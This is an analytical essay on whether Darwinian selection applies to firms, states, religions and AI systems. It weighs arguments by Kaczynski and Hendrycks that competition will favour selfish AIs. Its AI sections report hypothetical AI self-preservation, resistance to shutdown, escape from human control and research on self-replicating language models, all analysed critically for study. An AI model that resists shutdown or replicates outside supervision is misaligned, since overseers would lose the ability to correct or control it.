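# Natural selection as an argument for AI catastrophe: firms, states and AI systems as self-propagating agents

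## What natural selection requires and what it is said to act on

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ in traits that affect how well they survive or spread, and they pass those traits on. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain plants and animals. Other writers have extended it to anything that copies or enlarges itself, including firms, states, religions and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of them conclude that it will end badly for humans. The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine*.

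Two recent versions of the argument have drawn most of the discussion. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician then in prison for a series of mail bombings, argued in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011) that competition among nations, corporations and similar bodies will wreck the world they depend on. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and armies will give influence to AI systems with little regard for people. Both men start from the claim that selection is not limited to living things, which is the easiest part of their case to defend.

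### The three conditions

The usual starting point is a list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter.

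Fitness here means only the rate at which a variant survives, grows or leaves copies compared with other variants, not its health or merit.

Two strains of bacteria in a flask of broth meet all three conditions. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and daughter cells divide at their mother's rate. After five hours, the fast strain has doubled fifteen times and the slow one ten times. If they started in equal numbers, the fast strain now makes up about 97% of the population, even though both strains are growing and neither harms the other. Lewontin used a case like this, with more food than the bacteria could eat, to show that selection does not need scarcity.

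The list does not mention genes because Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, whatever its cause. He wrote that it could come from Mendelian, cytoplasmic or cultural inheritance. The individuals do not have to be organisms either. Lewontin described selection among RNA molecules in a test tube, in experiments where Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of its chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which were copied faster. When the mixture contained a substance that slows RNA synthesis, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute.

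Lewontin thought the same logic could apply to populations, species and whole ecological communities. But he complained that there was almost no direct evidence for selection on units other than the individual organism, and found it remarkable that so many biologists accepted the idea anyway. The generality of the conditions is a reason to investigate whether selection acts on firms or AI systems, but it is not evidence of whether it does.

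Units of selection are also nested, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle in the cell crowds out its normal counterpart, so it spreads within each mould even though selection between moulds works against it, because a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Anyone who says that selection favours some trait in a corporation therefore has to say whether the competition is among departments, corporations or nations.

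### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions are a good rule of thumb, but they do not guarantee change. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) collected the exceptions in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. He pointed out that the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not, which fits Lewontin's later wording. He also described populations that have variation, fitness differences and heredity but do not change, because offspring tend to differ from their parents in one direction while selection favors the other.

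An equation by George Price, who came to evolutionary theory after working as a chemist on the Manhattan Project, keeps the two effects apart:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, such as height, and Δz̄ is the change in its average between an earlier population and a later one. Each member of the earlier population has fitness w, and the average fitness is w̄. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E is the average over all the parents, and Cov is covariance, which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness.

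The first term measures selection, which is how much the average changes because some members contribute more than others to the later population. The second term measures change during transmission, which is the average difference between parents and offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has. It includes every change not due to selection, such as copying errors and deliberate alteration.

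Frank (2012) sets out the derivation in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Type i makes up a share q of the earlier population, and its descendants make up a share q′ = qw/w̄ of the later one. The later average is the sum of q′z′ over all types, and the earlier average is the sum of qz. Subtracting the earlier average from the later one, then adding and subtracting the sum of q′z, gives the sum of (q′ − q)z, which equals the covariance term, plus the sum of q′(z′ − z), which equals the transmission term.

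The selection and transmission terms can cancel. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a population of two large individuals (z = 2) and two small ones (z = 1). One way to fill in the numbers is for the first large individual to have two large offspring, the second large individual to have one small offspring, one small individual to have one small offspring, and the other to have none. Large individuals have left three offspring and small ones only one, so the selection term is +0.25. But one large parent had a small child, so the transmission term is −0.25. The new generation again has two large members and two small.

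An earlier article in Frank's series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), explains that selection often improves a trait while decay in transmission pushes it the other way. Even strong selection can achieve very little when successors do not closely resemble their predecessors, as may happen when a new management reorganises a company.

Price meant his mathematics to cover "selection in general", and researchers have since applied it to languages (*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*) and to the institutions of online communities (*Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*). Critics say the equation is too general to be of much use. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score one goal more than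 the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but replies that a child learning football does need to know that goals decide the match. In his view, the equation defines selection, and a prediction needs a further model of the particular case.

The equation holds wherever someone can match later things to earlier ones, so showing that it holds for corporations establishes almost nothing. For firms and AI systems, the informative questions are which traits correlate with fitness, how strongly, and how faithfully successors keep them.

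A trait can also covary with reproduction without helping to cause it. If the firms that grow fastest happen to have the grandest lobbies, lobbies will become grander on average, whether or not they contribute to growth. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds a causal requirement that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help to cause the differences in reproduction. Otherwise the trait has spread by luck, or because it occurred alongside something else that caused those differences.

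### Self-propagating systems

Kaczynski used the term "self-propagating system" for everything he thought selection acts on. Such a system tends to promote its own survival and propagation. It can do so by giving rise to new systems that share some of its traits, or by indefinitely increasing its own size or power. Organisms are his plainest examples, but he also includes wolf packs, beehives and the human groups that interest him most, such as nations, corporations, labour unions, political parties and schools of thought. His definition does not require intention. Bees do not plan the spread of their hive, and a corporation might expand in ways that none of its employees intends.

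His principle of selection is that the systems best suited to survive and propagate themselves tend to do so better than others. He calls this "an obvious tautology" but says it is useful for drawing attention to factors people might overlook. His substantive claims are the propositions he adds to it about foresight, dependence and scale.

The definition is wider than Lewontin's conditions because it counts growth as well as reproduction. An empire that conquers its neighbours grows without producing a second empire. Boudry and Friederich list empires and human societies among the marginal cases of natural selection, because they grow at different rates without clearly defined acts of reproduction. The Price equation can accommodate these cases. Gardner notes that one may give larger individuals more weight, and an empire that doubles in size can then count as having a fitness of two. This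 leaves open whether growth can do what reproduction does in biology.

### What persistence and growth cannot easily build

Reproduction matters because it multiplies the carriers of a useful change. Suppose the next improvement on that change arises in one carrier in a million each year. It would take about a million years to appear if there were only one carrier, but about a year if there were already a million. An eye or an immune system needs a long series of such improvements, each building on the last, and reproduction makes each one likely to appear sooner.

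Survival alone works more like a filter. Of a hundred old companies, the thirty still trading after a depression may well share some feature that helped them, such as low debt, but no copies of them replace the other seventy. Growth probably falls between survival alone and reproduction. A larger organization has more places where something useful can arise, but a good idea in one province of an empire does not produce new empires that inherit it.

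Biologists and philosophers have debated this point at length in discussing the Gaia hypothesis, the proposal that life on Earth regulates the planet's conditions for its own benefit. There is only one known biosphere and it has no offspring, so defenders of the hypothesis have looked for a form of selection that works through persistence. In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, Hermida and Okasha (2025) accept that in a population of potentially immortal things that never reproduce, those that happen to acquire a helpful change will last longer and come to predominate. They are willing to call this natural selection, but conclude that it can explain only why a trait persists or becomes more common, not how it first appeared. In *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, Boyle (2025) reports a stronger objection, that without repeated copying and mutation,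 selection may only sort existing variants, whose variety can only shrink.

The best reply is that large things have parts that do reproduce. *Darwinizing Gaia* defends selection among clades, a clade being an ancestor and all its descendants. Clades do not reproduce, but some outlast others, and the organisms inside them constantly supply new variation. States seem similar, since laws, officials and firms turn over within them. But then much of the innovation happens among the parts, where selection may favour something quite different from the survival of the whole.

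Population size also matters, because chance averages out in a large population but can dominate a small one. Hermida and Okasha argue that if there is only one lineage, nobody can tell whether it lasted because of its traits or by luck, just as one toss cannot show whether a coin is biased. A handful of superpowers is closer to that case than to a large population such as the bacteria in a flask.

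States and companies can still become sophisticated, because people design them and learn from their failures. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can act on variation that someone has steered towards a useful end, but says selection may then explain less of the result.

### Two arguments that look similar

Two other arguments for expecting trouble from AI also mention evolution or survival, and discussions often run them together with the argument from selection.

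One argument compares the training of an AI system to evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans came to want things like sweet food and sex, and now use contraception. Training, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to raise its score on some task, might likewise produce a system that wants something other than what its trainers rewarded. This argument concerns what happens inside one system while people build it. An example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, which Hermida and Okasha retell, shows how this differs from natural selection among AI systems. If every child in a class is good at music, each may have had years of lessons, or the school may admit only children who pass a music exam. Training is like the lessons, since it changes a single system. Natural selection among AI systems is like the exam, and would operate even if nobody trained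 the systems any further.

The other argument is called instrumental convergence. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it still exists and has resources, so a capable AI system has reason to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goal is. Steve Omohundro, an early proponent, expected "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless designers explicitly prevented it. A single AI system with no rivals or ancestors could reason this way, whereas selection needs a varied population but no reasoning, as the bacteria show.

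Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside and examine selection alone, while Hendrycks mixes the two. In his story of how AI systems might escape control, many of them develop self-preservation because they cannot achieve their goals unless they keep functioning. That reason comes from their goals and would hold without any competition. Evidence that an AI system resists being switched off would therefore not show that selection had taken place.

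### The chain of claims

Taken at full strength, the argument from natural selection to catastrophe needs five claims:

1. The conditions for natural selection hold for firms, states or AI systems.
2. Selection among them favours selfish systems, meaning those that further their own survival or spread at others' expense, with or without any conscious motive.
3. Humans cannot select otherwise, by keeping the systems that serve them and discarding the rest.
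4. The winners ruin human prospects, either by pushing people aside or by destroying what people need to live.
5. Nothing can stop the process.

Hendrycks supplies the first four for AI, in guarded terms. He writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development, that it tends to produce selfishness, and that the most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish. He then proposes countermeasures, so he does not claim that the process is unstoppable. Kaczynski does, calling global disaster "a near certainty", although he admits he cannot prove the propositions behind this and offers them as intuitively plausible. Boudry and Friederich accept only a conditional version, in which AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced on their own, without human supervision.

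Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Selection could act on AI systems and favour obedient ones, if obedient systems are copied more often. Selfish firms could drive out generous ones and still leave their customers better off.

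## Whether firms, states and religions evolve by selection

Economists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether markets select firms as nature selects organisms. The debate began as a defence of the standard assumption that firms maximise profits. Critics objected that managers rarely know enough to do so. Some economists answered that managers' knowledge hardly matters, because competition removes the firms that fail to maximise profits. Political scientists later made a similar argument about states and war, and some biologists made one about religions.

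### Profit as the test of survival

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where traffic will still be moving, even though no traveller planned their route. If the petrol stations move to a different road, the pattern of traffic changes too.

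Firms are like the travellers in this account. Those that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to the result. A firm can survive without making the largest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

Selection lets economists predict how a population of firms will change even if no firm adapts. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire says that he has not changed his labour force. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs, so they are more likely to survive, and the average surviving firm uses less labour than before.

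Alchian also warned that luck alone can produce long survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years, though the game involves no skill. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many companies started alongside it.

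Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that firms behave as if they were seeking to maximise their expected returns, because a business that behaves otherwise will "tend to lose resources" and can survive only with outside help. The economist Stephen Enke had already made a similar claim about industries with active competition, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*. But selection can only operate among existing firms. If none of them maximises its profits, only Alchian's weaker claim holds.

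Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, rejected biological analogies for firms in 1952. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, describes two objections she raised. The first was that the analogies leave out human intention, though the search for profit is central to any explanation of what firms do. She thought that treating innovations as chance mutations left them unexplained. The second objection was political. She wrote that leaving the development of firms to laws of nature surrounds their growth with an "aura of 'naturalness'" and even inevitability, and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to breeding a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around it.

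Penrose's first objection does not refute Alchian, who accepted that people act with purpose and denied only that his predictions depended on it. The objection does matter for explaining where new practices come from, since a market selects only among practices people have already tried. Late in life, Penrose softened her position and praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics.

Alchian named imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, but he said little about how a firm retains practices that work. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that firms inherit routines. A routine is a settled way of doing something, such as how a factory schedules its machines or how a company decides what to spend on research. It can outlast the people who carry it out because new staff learn it from existing staff. Profitable firms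 expand, and their routines govern a larger share of the industry. Firms in trouble search for new routines by experimenting or copying rivals. Nelson and Winter called the theory Lamarckian, after the pre-Darwinian idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

In one of their models, firms pay for expansion out of retained earnings, all firms have access to the same technology, and prices are fixed. The firms that maximise profits then have the most to reinvest, so they grow fastest and come to dominate, as Friedman expected. Later work showed that this result depends heavily on the fixed prices.

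### How well firms copy themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that firms do not evolve in the way that builds complex things, although he accepts that they compete and that incompetent ones go bust. Much of a company's character comes from its leading officers, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". A spin-off may resemble its parent a little, but if the resemblance is gone after four generations, selection can accumulate at most about four generations of progress.

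DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population. Because the gene is still the same at the end, another gene that depends on it can start to spread. He thinks that even if companies copied themselves perfectly, they would have had time for ten generations at most.

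Yudkowsky compares how much selection and design contribute, measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a depression that puts half the firms in an industry out of business supplies about one bit. A complex feature of a company takes hundreds of bits to specify. He concludes that people supply nearly all of these by thinking, and that bankruptcy adds a few.

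The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations vary and undergo selection but do not replicate. If they did replicate, an exceptional company would clone itself and take over one industry after another until its own more efficient descendants displaced it. By now, every firm might descend from a single ancestor of fifty years ago. Instead, successful companies grow sluggish and struggle to preserve their culture, while the firms they buy keep their own character. Gwern contrasts this with software, which people can copy exactly and then improve.

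Neither essay measures how closely new firms resemble old ones, though some evidence suggests that the resemblance can matter. Steven Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital of the U.S. Automobile Industry*, found that among car makers founded by former employees of other car makers, those whose founders came from the leading firms tended to last longer. How faithful the copy is also depends on what firms are copying. A restaurant chain can use a manual to reproduce its kitchens and menus in many towns, but perhaps not its founder's judgement.

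The Price equation separates change due to selection from change during transmission, so it can show how faithfully a trait must be passed on for selection to spread it. Suppose 20% of the firms in an industry are reckless, with a fitness of 1.2, and the rest are cautious, with a fitness of 1.0. A firm's successor may be a spin-off or the same firm under its next management. A quarter of the reckless firms' successors are cautious, as are all of the cautious firms' successors.

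Average fitness is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.04. Selection alone would raise the reckless share to 0.24/1.04, or 23.1%, so the selection term is +0.031. Successors that turn cautious make up 0.06/1.04, or 5.8%, of the new population, so the transmission term is −0.058. The reckless share therefore falls from 20% to 17.3%, even though reckless firms are 20% fitter than cautious ones. If the fitness values and the rate at which successors turn cautious stay the same, the reckless share keeps falling towards zero.

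If only a tenth of the successors turned cautious, the reckless share would rise and settle at 40%, where the advantage of recklessness exactly makes up for the successors that abandon it. Biologists call this mutation-selection balance.

Imitation can also sustain or spread a trait that firms pass on unreliably to their successors. In the earlier case, a quarter of reckless firms' successors turn cautious. If 3.5% of cautious firms' successors become reckless because they have seen recklessness succeed, the reckless share holds steady at 20%, and if more do so, it grows. Such copying between contemporaries, called horizontal transmission, was central to Alchian's theory. He expected firms in an uncertain world to copy whatever successful firms had in common. Some would copy inaccurately, and a few of their mistakes would turn out to be improvements.

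A reader who replied to Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that his conditions are for building complex structures, and that selection can have large effects without building anything. The reader imagined tiny self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them copying. If the circuit fails in one machine, its descendants inherit the fault and overrun everything after a single step of selection. The same could be true of companies. A company needs hundreds of good decisions to build a new production system, but only one to stop paying for safety inspections. The heredity objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that selection designs sophisticated corporations than against the idea that it spreads simple bad habits.

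### Productivity gaps and company deaths

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, although one would expect them to become about equally efficient if markets selected strongly for efficiency and firms inherited or copied it well. Chad Syverson (2011) reviewed studies of individual factories in *What Determines Productivity?*. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Studies of China and India put the ratio above five to one. About 60 to 80% of a plant's lead or lag in one year remains the next year.

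The studies show selection, since less productive plants are more likely to close. But selection is too weak, or copying too difficult, to eliminate the productivity gap between plants. Some of that gap may reflect prices rather than inefficiency, because many studies measure output by its sales value, which makes a plant that can charge high prices look productive.

Company lifespans also support selection less than one might expect. *The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp, Hamilton, West and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within roughly a decade of entering the records, whatever their line of business, and a company's risk of disappearing did not depend on its age. At that rate, about one in a thousand would last a century.

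If some companies had a lasting advantage, the weak ones would tend to disappear early, and the death rate among the rest would fall as they aged. The flat death rate suggests that whatever helps a company survive one decade gives it little protection in the next. But the data are an imperfect test, because mergers and takeovers account for many more of the disappearances than bankruptcy does, and a merger may spread a company's routines even as its name disappears.

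### Which firms last longest

Another problem with Friedman's argument is that maximising profit and surviving are different goals. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) proved that a firm that strictly maximises profit in their model has zero probability of surviving forever.

In the model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average that its owner can influence. The owner also decides how much of the firm's money to pay out, and the firm goes bankrupt if the money runs out. Profit here means the expected total of payments to the investors, with later payments counting for less.

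Investors have to wait for any money left in the firm. Leaving some there is worthwhile because it protects the firm and helps it earn, but each further dollar adds less, and beyond a certain level of capital the investors do better to take the money. An owner who maximises profit therefore pays out everything above that level. A long enough run of losses can exhaust this limited capital, and such a run is bound to come if the firm operates indefinitely. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the firm would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium.

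If an owner pays out at a steady rate below the firm's average earnings, the cushion tends to grow, and the larger it gets, the less likely a run of losses is to exhaust it. The firm may still fail early, but it has some chance of surviving forever.

Dutta and Radner argue that an owner who hoards money can still attract investors. The most productive firms are scarce, so the going rate of return is lower than the best firms could pay. A firm with better prospects than the marginal one can offer investors that rate and still keep some money in reserve. If new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the cautious firms that survive accumulate while the profit maximisers keep failing, and the maximisers' share of all firms eventually shrinks to zero.

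The outcome the theorem predicts may take longer to arrive than any industry has existed, and Dutta and Radner leave open the possibility that the result could change if firms could take each other over. The theorem also assumes that nobody can copy the most productive firms without limit, although they argue that imitation with a delay would make little difference. Even so, it shows that selection by bankruptcy can favor a large reserve over a high return, so the claim that only the greediest firms will survive competition needs a further argument.

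In some models, competition rewards firms for harming their rivals, even at their own expense. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers firms with market power, meaning that each is large enough to affect the others' profits. Suppose two firms earn 10 each, and one floods the market so that its own profit falls to 8 and its rival's to 5. It is less safe than before, but it may now outlast the rival. Schaffer calls such behaviour spiteful. It would be pointless in a market with thousands of small firms, because no single firm can do much harm to the rest.

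Fitness also depends on which other firms are around. Blume and Easley report their own earlier finding that Nelson and Winter's result is less secure when prices can move. As some firms grow, they change the prices that everyone faces, and therefore which kind of firm is most profitable. The market may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Blume and Easley conclude that selection works much as the early writers supposed, but only in some economies.

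Their survey also describes a case in which the early writers were right. If investors can trade on every possible future event and are all equally patient, those with correct beliefs end up with all the wealth, because everyone else has bet on futures that do not happen. This result can fail if some of those trades are unavailable. Over-optimistic investors may push the price of an asset so high that well-informed investors rationally choose to spend more now and save less. The well-informed investors can then disappear from the market.

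### War and the survival of states

States seem to face a harsher form of selection. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, estimated in *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975) that Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. His explanation was that "war made the state, and the state made war". Rulers who wanted to fight needed soldiers and money, so they built tax offices, courts and permanent armies, which made them better at fighting the next war. Rulers who failed to build these institutions tended to lose their land to those who had.

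Picking 25 units out of 500 supplies a little over four bits of selection, by Yudkowsky's way of counting. That is enough to favour states with a tax office over states without one, but far too little to design the tax office. Rulers and their officials designed it, often by studying their neighbours. Also, some of the units that disappeared joined larger states by marriage or treaty rather than being conquered.

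Hendrik Spruyt (1994), in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, doubted that war alone explained the spread of territorial states. Late medieval Europe had several kinds of political organisation that could raise large sums, including the city-states of Italy and the Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns in northern Europe. The League could win wars, but it had no central authority that could standardise weights and coinage or hold its towns to a treaty, so other powers found it hard to deal with. Kings who ruled a defined territory could make binding commitments, and they preferred to deal with others who could. In Spruyt's account, territorial states spread partly because they worked better and partly because rulers copied them and recognised states like their own.

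In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz based his model of competition among states directly on the economics of firms. No government stands above states to protect them, so those that neglect their own defence suffer for it, and the rest copy the methods of the most successful. He expected this to make states more alike. Waltz also noted that few states die, whereas many firms do. Selection that works mainly through imitation can happen without many deaths, but governments must be able to identify what made others successful, which is harder than seeing that they succeeded.

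In *State Death*, Tanisha Fazal (2007) counted state deaths since 1816, defining a death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. About a third of the states in her data died, roughly three-quarters of them violently. Almost all the violent deaths came before the end of the Second World War. Conquest has been rare since then, though North Vietnam did absorb South Vietnam. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an international coalition restored Kuwait's independence within a year.

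Fazal also found that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die. Poland, caught between Germany and the Soviet Union in 1939, is an example. This weakens the case for natural selection even in the violent period. If states die because of where they lie, the neighbours that survive on safer ground need not have better institutions to pass on.

Fazal attributes the change after 1945 largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported. The norm also protected new states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, and many of the newer members could not have defended themselves against a determined neighbour. In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), Jeffrey Herbst argued that because African governments faced little danger of conquest after independence, they had less reason than European rulers once had to build strong tax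 systems. These states still competed in other ways, but losing was much less likely to destroy them.

### Religions as groups that outcompete others

Religions differ from firms and states in that believers pass them on to their children as well as to strangers. In *Darwin's Cathedral*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson (2002) treats religious communities as units of selection. He starts from the conflict between selection within groups and selection between them. Shirkers tend to do better than helpers in the same group, but a group full of helpers may do better than a group full of shirkers. Helpful behaviour can therefore spread if groups differ enough and compete hard enough.

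Wilson argues that religions make this possible by getting people to cooperate and by punishing those who do not. One of his main cases is Geneva under the reformer John Calvin, where the church taught a detailed code of conduct and held its own ministers to it. Another is the water temples of Bali, whose priests help rice farmers coordinate when to flood their fields.

To avoid choosing only examples that fit his theory, Wilson drew a random sample of 35 religions from an encyclopedia and examined what scholars had written about each. He concluded that most brought their members practical benefits through cooperation. This is better evidence than a few hand-picked cases, but religions that failed immediately are unlikely to have an encyclopedia entry. The sample also cannot show whether the helpful features spread because groups with them displaced groups without them, since people might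 have designed the features or borrowed them from elsewhere.

In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40. If their number grew by 40% every decade, or about 3.4% a year, there would be 6.3 million by 300 and 33.9 million by 350, which was more than half of his estimate for the population of the Roman Empire. Growth at this rate would not have required mass conversions or miracles, and Stark pointed out that the Mormons had grown at a similar pace for a century.

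Stark's calculation shows that ordinary growth would have been enough, but not that growth was steady, because he chose the rate to fit historians' estimates of the later numbers. His explanations for the growth are more useful for judging whether selection was at work. He argued that Christians had more surviving children, since they condemned abortion and the killing of infants, and that they nursed each other through epidemics that killed many of their neighbours. Darwin described the same kinds of differences in birth and survival. Stark gave at least as much weight to conversion through friends and relatives, which is horizontal transmission and can spread a faith even if its members have no more children than anyone else.

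Supporters of cultural group selection have themselves found that it is slow. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), by Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, collects reports of warfare among peoples in New Guinea, where between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared in each generation, depending on the region. It estimates that a single helpful trait would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread through group extinction, so this process cannot explain faster changes. Christianity grew from a few thousand followers to an imperial religion in under three centuries, which suggests that group extinction contributed little to its spread.

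Gwern makes the same objection about cultures as about companies. Large cultures rarely die out, each has thousands of practices, and new fashions and neighbours constantly change those practices, so any selection mostly removes recent errors. He thinks farming is an exception because bad harvests give quick, clear feedback, whereas useless practices in traditional medicine can last for centuries. Defenders of cultural evolution accept that harmful practices can spread, so the two sides disagree mainly about what proportion of practices are useful.

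The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, objects to comparing the spread of religions to natural selection. A successful religion usually gets bigger rather than producing daughter religions that differ by blind mutation, and its founders and leaders work out many of its successful features on purpose. He thinks calling the result natural selection adds nothing to the history. His objection is strongest for large churches, which grow much as empires do, and weaker for movements that keep splitting into new congregations, because one can count the new congregations and compare them with their parents.

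### What selection explained and what it missed

Selection explains why unproductive plants close and why industries change in ways no manager intended, as in Alchian's wage example. It gave economists no reason to expect such wide gaps between competitors, and it did not produce the profit maximisers Friedman hoped for. Among states, it helps to explain why so few of Europe's small principalities were left by 1900 and why the remaining governments could all raise taxes and armies. Nobody could have used it to predict that conquest would become rare after 1945, just when a few countries had become far stronger than all the others. Selection also explains why a religion becomes more common when its members have large families and keep their children in the faith. Nobody could have used it to predict that Christianity, among the many cults of the first-century Roman Empire, would be the one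 to spread.

The change among states is most relevant to Kaczynski's argument, because he counts nations among his self-propagating systems. Weak states survived after 1945 because powerful governments, for their own reasons, deterred conquest. The conditions that determine which traits survive can change within a few years, and sometimes the competitors themselves change them.

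## Whether AI systems form lineages that inherit and vary

Firms copy themselves badly, which limits what selection among them can achieve. By contrast, a trained AI model is a computer file, so anyone who has it can copy it exactly. But natural selection also needs the copies to differ, and people deliberately introduce most of the differences between AI systems. How closely AI development resembles Darwinian evolution therefore depends partly on which part of it one treats as reproducing.

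### What reproduces

The simplest unit that could form a lineage is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on narrower material. An agent is a larger unit, made up of a model and the instructions, memory and software tools it uses to carry out tasks. The unit could also be a product line, such as OpenAI's GPT series, or the company behind it.

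| Unit | What successors receive | What differs | Who causes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every number, exactly | Nothing, until someone trains the copy | The developer |
| Fine-tuned variant | The parent's weights, slightly adjusted | Skills, languages, licence | Any developer with access to the parent |
| Agent | Instructions, memory, tools | Any of these, or the model underneath | Developers, users and the agent itself |
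| Product line | Training methods, data, brand | Size, design, behaviour | The company's engineers |
| Company | Staff, routines, know-how | Strategy, management | Founders, managers, imitators |

The choice of unit affects which traits are inherited. Suppose an agent misleads customers because of one line in its instructions. A new agent built from only its weights won't inherit the fault, but a different model given the same instructions may.

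Parts of the same agent can also change at different rates. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) describes 12 runs in which a program called HarnessX revised an agent between rounds of test tasks. HarnessX rewrote the agent's standing instructions in most rounds but never changed its tools or their code. Under HarnessX, a trait in the tool code would pass on much more faithfully than one in the instructions.

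Product lines are further from biological reproduction. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making varied copies of itself. When engineers train a new model from scratch, it inherits none of its predecessor's weights. Any resemblance comes from shared methods, data and staff, much as it does between a company and its spin-offs.

AI systems can also pass on what they learn during use. Most animals cannot, because only changes in their eggs or sperm reach their offspring. An ordinary chatbot cannot either, because conversations do not change its weights, but an agent with a lasting memory can pass its notes to every copy. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) uses the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. According to a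 press release on the work from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's three conditions are a minimum, and very different processes can meet them. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith proposed asking how Darwinian a process is. He placed populations in a space whose dimensions are features they have to different degrees, such as how accurately their members reproduce and how far success depends on the members' own characteristics rather than on accident. In paradigmatic cases, copying is accurate but imperfect, variation is plentiful, and small changes usually have small effects on fitness. Marginal cases lack some of these features, as with slime moulds, which have no clear divide between generations.

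AI systems can be marginal cases of natural selection because they are copied too exactly. Suppose a company has ten models, makes only exact copies, and copies whichever one customers like best. The favourite will replace the others, but once all the copies are identical, selection can cause no further change. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero when every member has the same trait, and the transmission term is zero when every successor matches its parent. Boudry and Friederich say that most computer viruses are like this because they multiply without any source of variation.

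*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) showed that a language model could replicate itself with heritable variation, using a "genome" of computer code that a larger model had written. But the simplest replicator copied itself too well for selection to improve it, so the researchers deliberately built a poor one. They also needed places in the genome where a mutation would change the replicator slightly without breaking it, which is hard to arrange in ordinary program code.

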